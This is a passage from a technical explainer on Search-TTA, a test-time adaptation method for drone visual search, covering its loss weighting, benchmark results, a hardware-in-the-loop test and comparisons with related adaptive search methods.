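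The weights also mean that the best-fitting map is no longer an estimate of how common the targets are. If a region has the same intensity everywhere, and the drone has found n targets in m searched cells, the unweighted formula is highest at λ = n/m. The weighted formula is highest at

λ = (α_pos/α_neg) · n/m

With one find in the 36 observed patches of forest, this is 576/36 = 16, although a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. If the updates weren't small, a single find would push the whole forest towards the maximum score. This may help explain why adaptation did not always make the maps more accurate. In searches of up to 384 steps across the validation images, the average error, measured against reference maps, rose from 45.9% to 53.5% by the last find. For shorebirds alone, it fell from 59.2% to 50.4%. An inaccurate map can still help a planner if it ranks the right places higher than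 before.

### Large gains in a few searches

The table shows the share of targets found in the validation images. The "worst" images are those where the targets' actual locations scored lowest on the initial map. The greedy planner always moves in the direction that increases the score fastest.

| Planner and budget | Images | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 256 steps | all | 57.0% | 58.1% |
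| Learned, 256 steps | worst 5% | 27.8% | 34.1% |
| Learned, 256 steps | worst 1% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Learned, 384 steps | all | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Learned, 384 steps | worst 1% | 44.0% | 50.8% |
| Greedy, 384 steps | all | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Greedy, 384 steps | worst 1% | 32.7% | 34.9% |

The gain of 9.7 percentage points in the worst 1% of searches adds only about 0.1 points (0.01 × 9.7) to the average gain of 1.1 points. The worst 5% together contribute 0.3 points. In most other searches, the initial map was good enough that there was less to correct.

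The drone also gets evidence late in the search. In the 384-step searches, it needed about 100 steps to find its first target, and with about three targets per image, a better map could then help it find only about two more. Tan and colleagues add that the drone's narrow view makes results noisy, since it can miss a target by a single cell. With the larger budget, even a drone that ignored the map and swept the grid row by row found 71.5% of the targets, so better maps could add little.

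The worst 1% contains only 40 searches and roughly 124 targets, so the gain is about 12 more targets. The researchers also chose β and γ by comparing results on the same validation images. With β at 1/9 and four settings of γ from 1 to 4, searches in the worst 1% found between 24.6% and 29.1% of the targets, and the headline figure is the highest of the four results. All four beat the 19.4% found without adaptation, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than reported. With γ = 0, searches again found 19.4%, so the entire gain in this group depended on discounting early misses. A revised version of *Search-TTA* (2025), with 380,000 training images and 8,000 validation images, reports improvements of up to 30.0%, again mainly where the initial predictions were poor.

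Training the encoder on more satellite images raised the average share of targets found much more than adaptation did. Without adaptation, the learned planner found 47.7% of targets in 256 steps with an encoder that had no satellite fine-tuning, 52.8% after fine-tuning on 80,000 images and 57.0% after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Adaptation added about one percentage point in each case. With 384 steps and no fine-tuning, it lowered the share from 68.0% to 66.2%. Adaptation seems to work best when a generally good model is wrong about a particular place, and it can't replace training on the domain.

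### A real drone over a simulated valley

The researchers also tested Search-TTA with hardware in the loop, in which real equipment runs as part of a simulation. A palm-sized Crazyflie drone flew in an arena four metres square while a simulator moved a virtual drone through a 3D model of Yosemite Valley. The virtual drone's camera supplied the images, and a standard object detector was used to find virtual bears, which the researchers had placed near the sites of real sightings. The real drone could fly for only five minutes, so they shrank the simulated valley from 865 metres across to 280.

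The initial map gave low scores to parts of the dense forest, where most of the bears were. With adaptation, finding the first bear raised the scores there, and the drone found five bears in total. Without adaptation, it found three after flying almost the same distance.

The test shows that the detector, the map updates and the planner can work together quickly enough to guide a drone in flight. We can't judge from it how well the system would find bears in Yosemite, because the camera images were simulated, an external system supplied the drone's position, and there were no trees or wind. With only one flight for each version, the difference between five bears and three could be luck.

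### Learning from outcomes and learning without them

Search-TTA's basic idea comes from visual active search, in which an agent has an aerial image of a large area and a limited budget for inspecting parts of it. Early agents learned a single end-to-end policy. Sarkar, Jacobs and Vorobeychik (2023), in *A Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Visual Active Search*, found that such a policy could keep repeating its mistakes when the target changed. For example, one trained to find large vehicles kept searching the wrong places when it had to find small cars.

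They split the policy in two. A prediction module estimates the probability p_j that cell j contains a target, and a search module uses these probabilities, the results so far and the remaining budget to choose the next cell. Inspecting a cell reveals its true label y_j, which is 1 for a target and 0 otherwise. During use, the search module stays fixed, and after each inspection the prediction module updates its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

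−Σ_j [y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j)]

For cells the agent hasn't inspected, the module's own prediction replaces y_j. These cells contribute nothing to the gradient at the current weights, so only the inspected cells determine the direction of the first correction.

The two objectives are closely related. A miss adds −log(1 − p_j) to the cross-entropy loss, which is approximately p_j when p_j is small, and a find adds −log p_j. The unweighted Poisson formula has nearly the same terms, so Search-TTA's main changes are the loss weights, the resets and the much larger pretrained encoder. The 2023 method has the advantage of making the same kind of updates during training. Its search module is therefore trained on predictions that change during an episode, and its prediction module starts from parameters chosen to adapt well.

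When Tan and colleagues compared the methods on shorebirds with a budget of 256 steps, Search-TTA found 63.4% of the targets and the 2023 method found 53.0%. Without adaptation, Search-TTA's encoder and planner found 58.5%, so adaptation accounts for about half of the difference.

Both methods need feedback on whether each searched place contained a target. Many agents get no such feedback. Policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), which Hansen, Jangir and colleagues introduced in 2020, works without it. A PAD agent has an image encoder that feeds both its policy and a second network. In one version, the second network uses two successive observations to predict the action the agent took between them. The agent has a record of that action, so it can check the prediction without a label or reward. In a new environment, it keeps training the encoder on this task while the layers that choose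 actions stay fixed. PAD improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments, which included simulated control tasks with changed colours and backgrounds.

This kind of self-supervised loss suits observation shift. If new lighting degrades the encoder's features, training on action prediction can help it recover the ones that show how the agent moved. But the loss contains no information about where targets are. A drone could predict its own movements perfectly and still look for bears in the wrong terrain. Correcting that error requires feedback on where it has and hasn't found bears.

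### Reconstructing the unseen area

A satellite image of the whole area isn't always available. *DiffVAS* (Sarkar, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) considers a drone that sees only the cells it visits. The system fills in the rest with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. The model learned to complete aerial images from randomly chosen patches. Because early reconstructions are unreliable, the planner receives the real glimpses along with the reconstruction. Training rewards the planner for finding targets, for visiting cells that the model had reconstructed badly, and for improving the reconstruction as a whole.

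DiffVAS generates a guess about places the drone hasn't seen. New glimpses change this reconstruction, and the planner responds to the change. DiffVAS does not change its weights during the search, and it does not translate images from one domain to another, as the grasping systems did before deployment.

In tests on a grid of 25 cells, the drone could visit ten. In searches for planes, random search found an average of 3.92 cells with targets, the adaptive method from 2023 found 4.08, and DiffVAS found 5.24. Without the reconstruction, DiffVAS found only 4.03, so most of its advantage came from filling in the unseen area. When the methods were trained on one satellite dataset and tested on another with different targets, DiffVAS found 1.30 cells with sailing boats and the 2023 method found 0.49. However, the 2023 method was designed for an agent that sees the whole area, so these tests put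 it at a disadvantage. They also don't show how well DiffVAS would work when targets are as rare as in Search-TTA. Judging by random search's score, about ten of the 25 cells contained planes, whereas Search-TTA's drone typically had three targets in 576 cells.

### Drift, false leads and computing time

A model that keeps changing its weights can lose what it learned earlier. The risk is greatest when it learns from its own predictions. Some methods for image classifiers make the model more confident in whatever label it already ranks highest. This reinforces early mistakes, and the model may end up assigning nearly every image to a few classes. *Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-Language Navigation with Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that navigation agents that adapt as they go must balance plasticity and stability.

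Real search outcomes are a better guide than a model's own guesses, but repeated updates can still count the same outcome too many times. Search-TTA updates its map 12 times in a 256-step search. If each update started from the previous weights, a find in the first 20 steps would pull the encoder in the same direction 12 times. Search-TTA prevents this by resetting to the base weights before each update. The reset loses no evidence because every update uses the full record of finds and misses.

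Resetting does not help when the evidence is misleading. Suppose 90% of the bears in a valley are in the forest, and the drone gives this 3 to 1 odds over the alternative, that 90% are in the meadows. If it searches both equally and first finds a stray bear in a meadow, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the alternative, which now leads by 3 to 1. A find in the forest would restore the original odds, but the drone now has a reason to stay in the meadows and may run out of time first. Search-TTA reduces this risk by making early updates smaller. Its learning rate, which controls the size of an update, is 3.6 times as high at step 240 as at step 20. However, it also gives misses little weight, so finding nothing in the meadows corrects the map slowly.

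False detections would cause more trouble. In their main tests, Tan and colleagues assume that the drone always knows whether a cell contains a target, an assumption they list as a limitation. A drone that explores 256 cells finds about 1.8 real targets. If its detector raised false alarms in 1% of empty cells, it would also report about 2.5 targets that weren't there, so more than half of the finds used to correct the map would be false. A practical system would need to check each detection, perhaps with a second pass, or give uncertain ones less weight.

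Updating the model during the search takes little computing time. On a workstation graphics card, producing a map takes 0.11 seconds and an update takes 0.15, so the 12 updates in a 256-step search add less than two seconds. LISA, a much larger vision-language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, needed 0.42 seconds per map. Without adapting, it found 57.1% of the targets, one percentage point less than Search-TTA. However, a small drone can't carry a workstation card, so it would need a slower onboard computer or a radio link to a ground station.

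The researchers also tried a faster update, which adjusts a learned addition to the encoder's input instead of the encoder's weights. This took 0.05 seconds. With 256 steps, it found 57.3% of all targets and 28.0% in the worst 1% of images, close to the results of the full method. With 384 steps, it found 40.8% in the worst 1%, less than the 44.0% found without adaptation.
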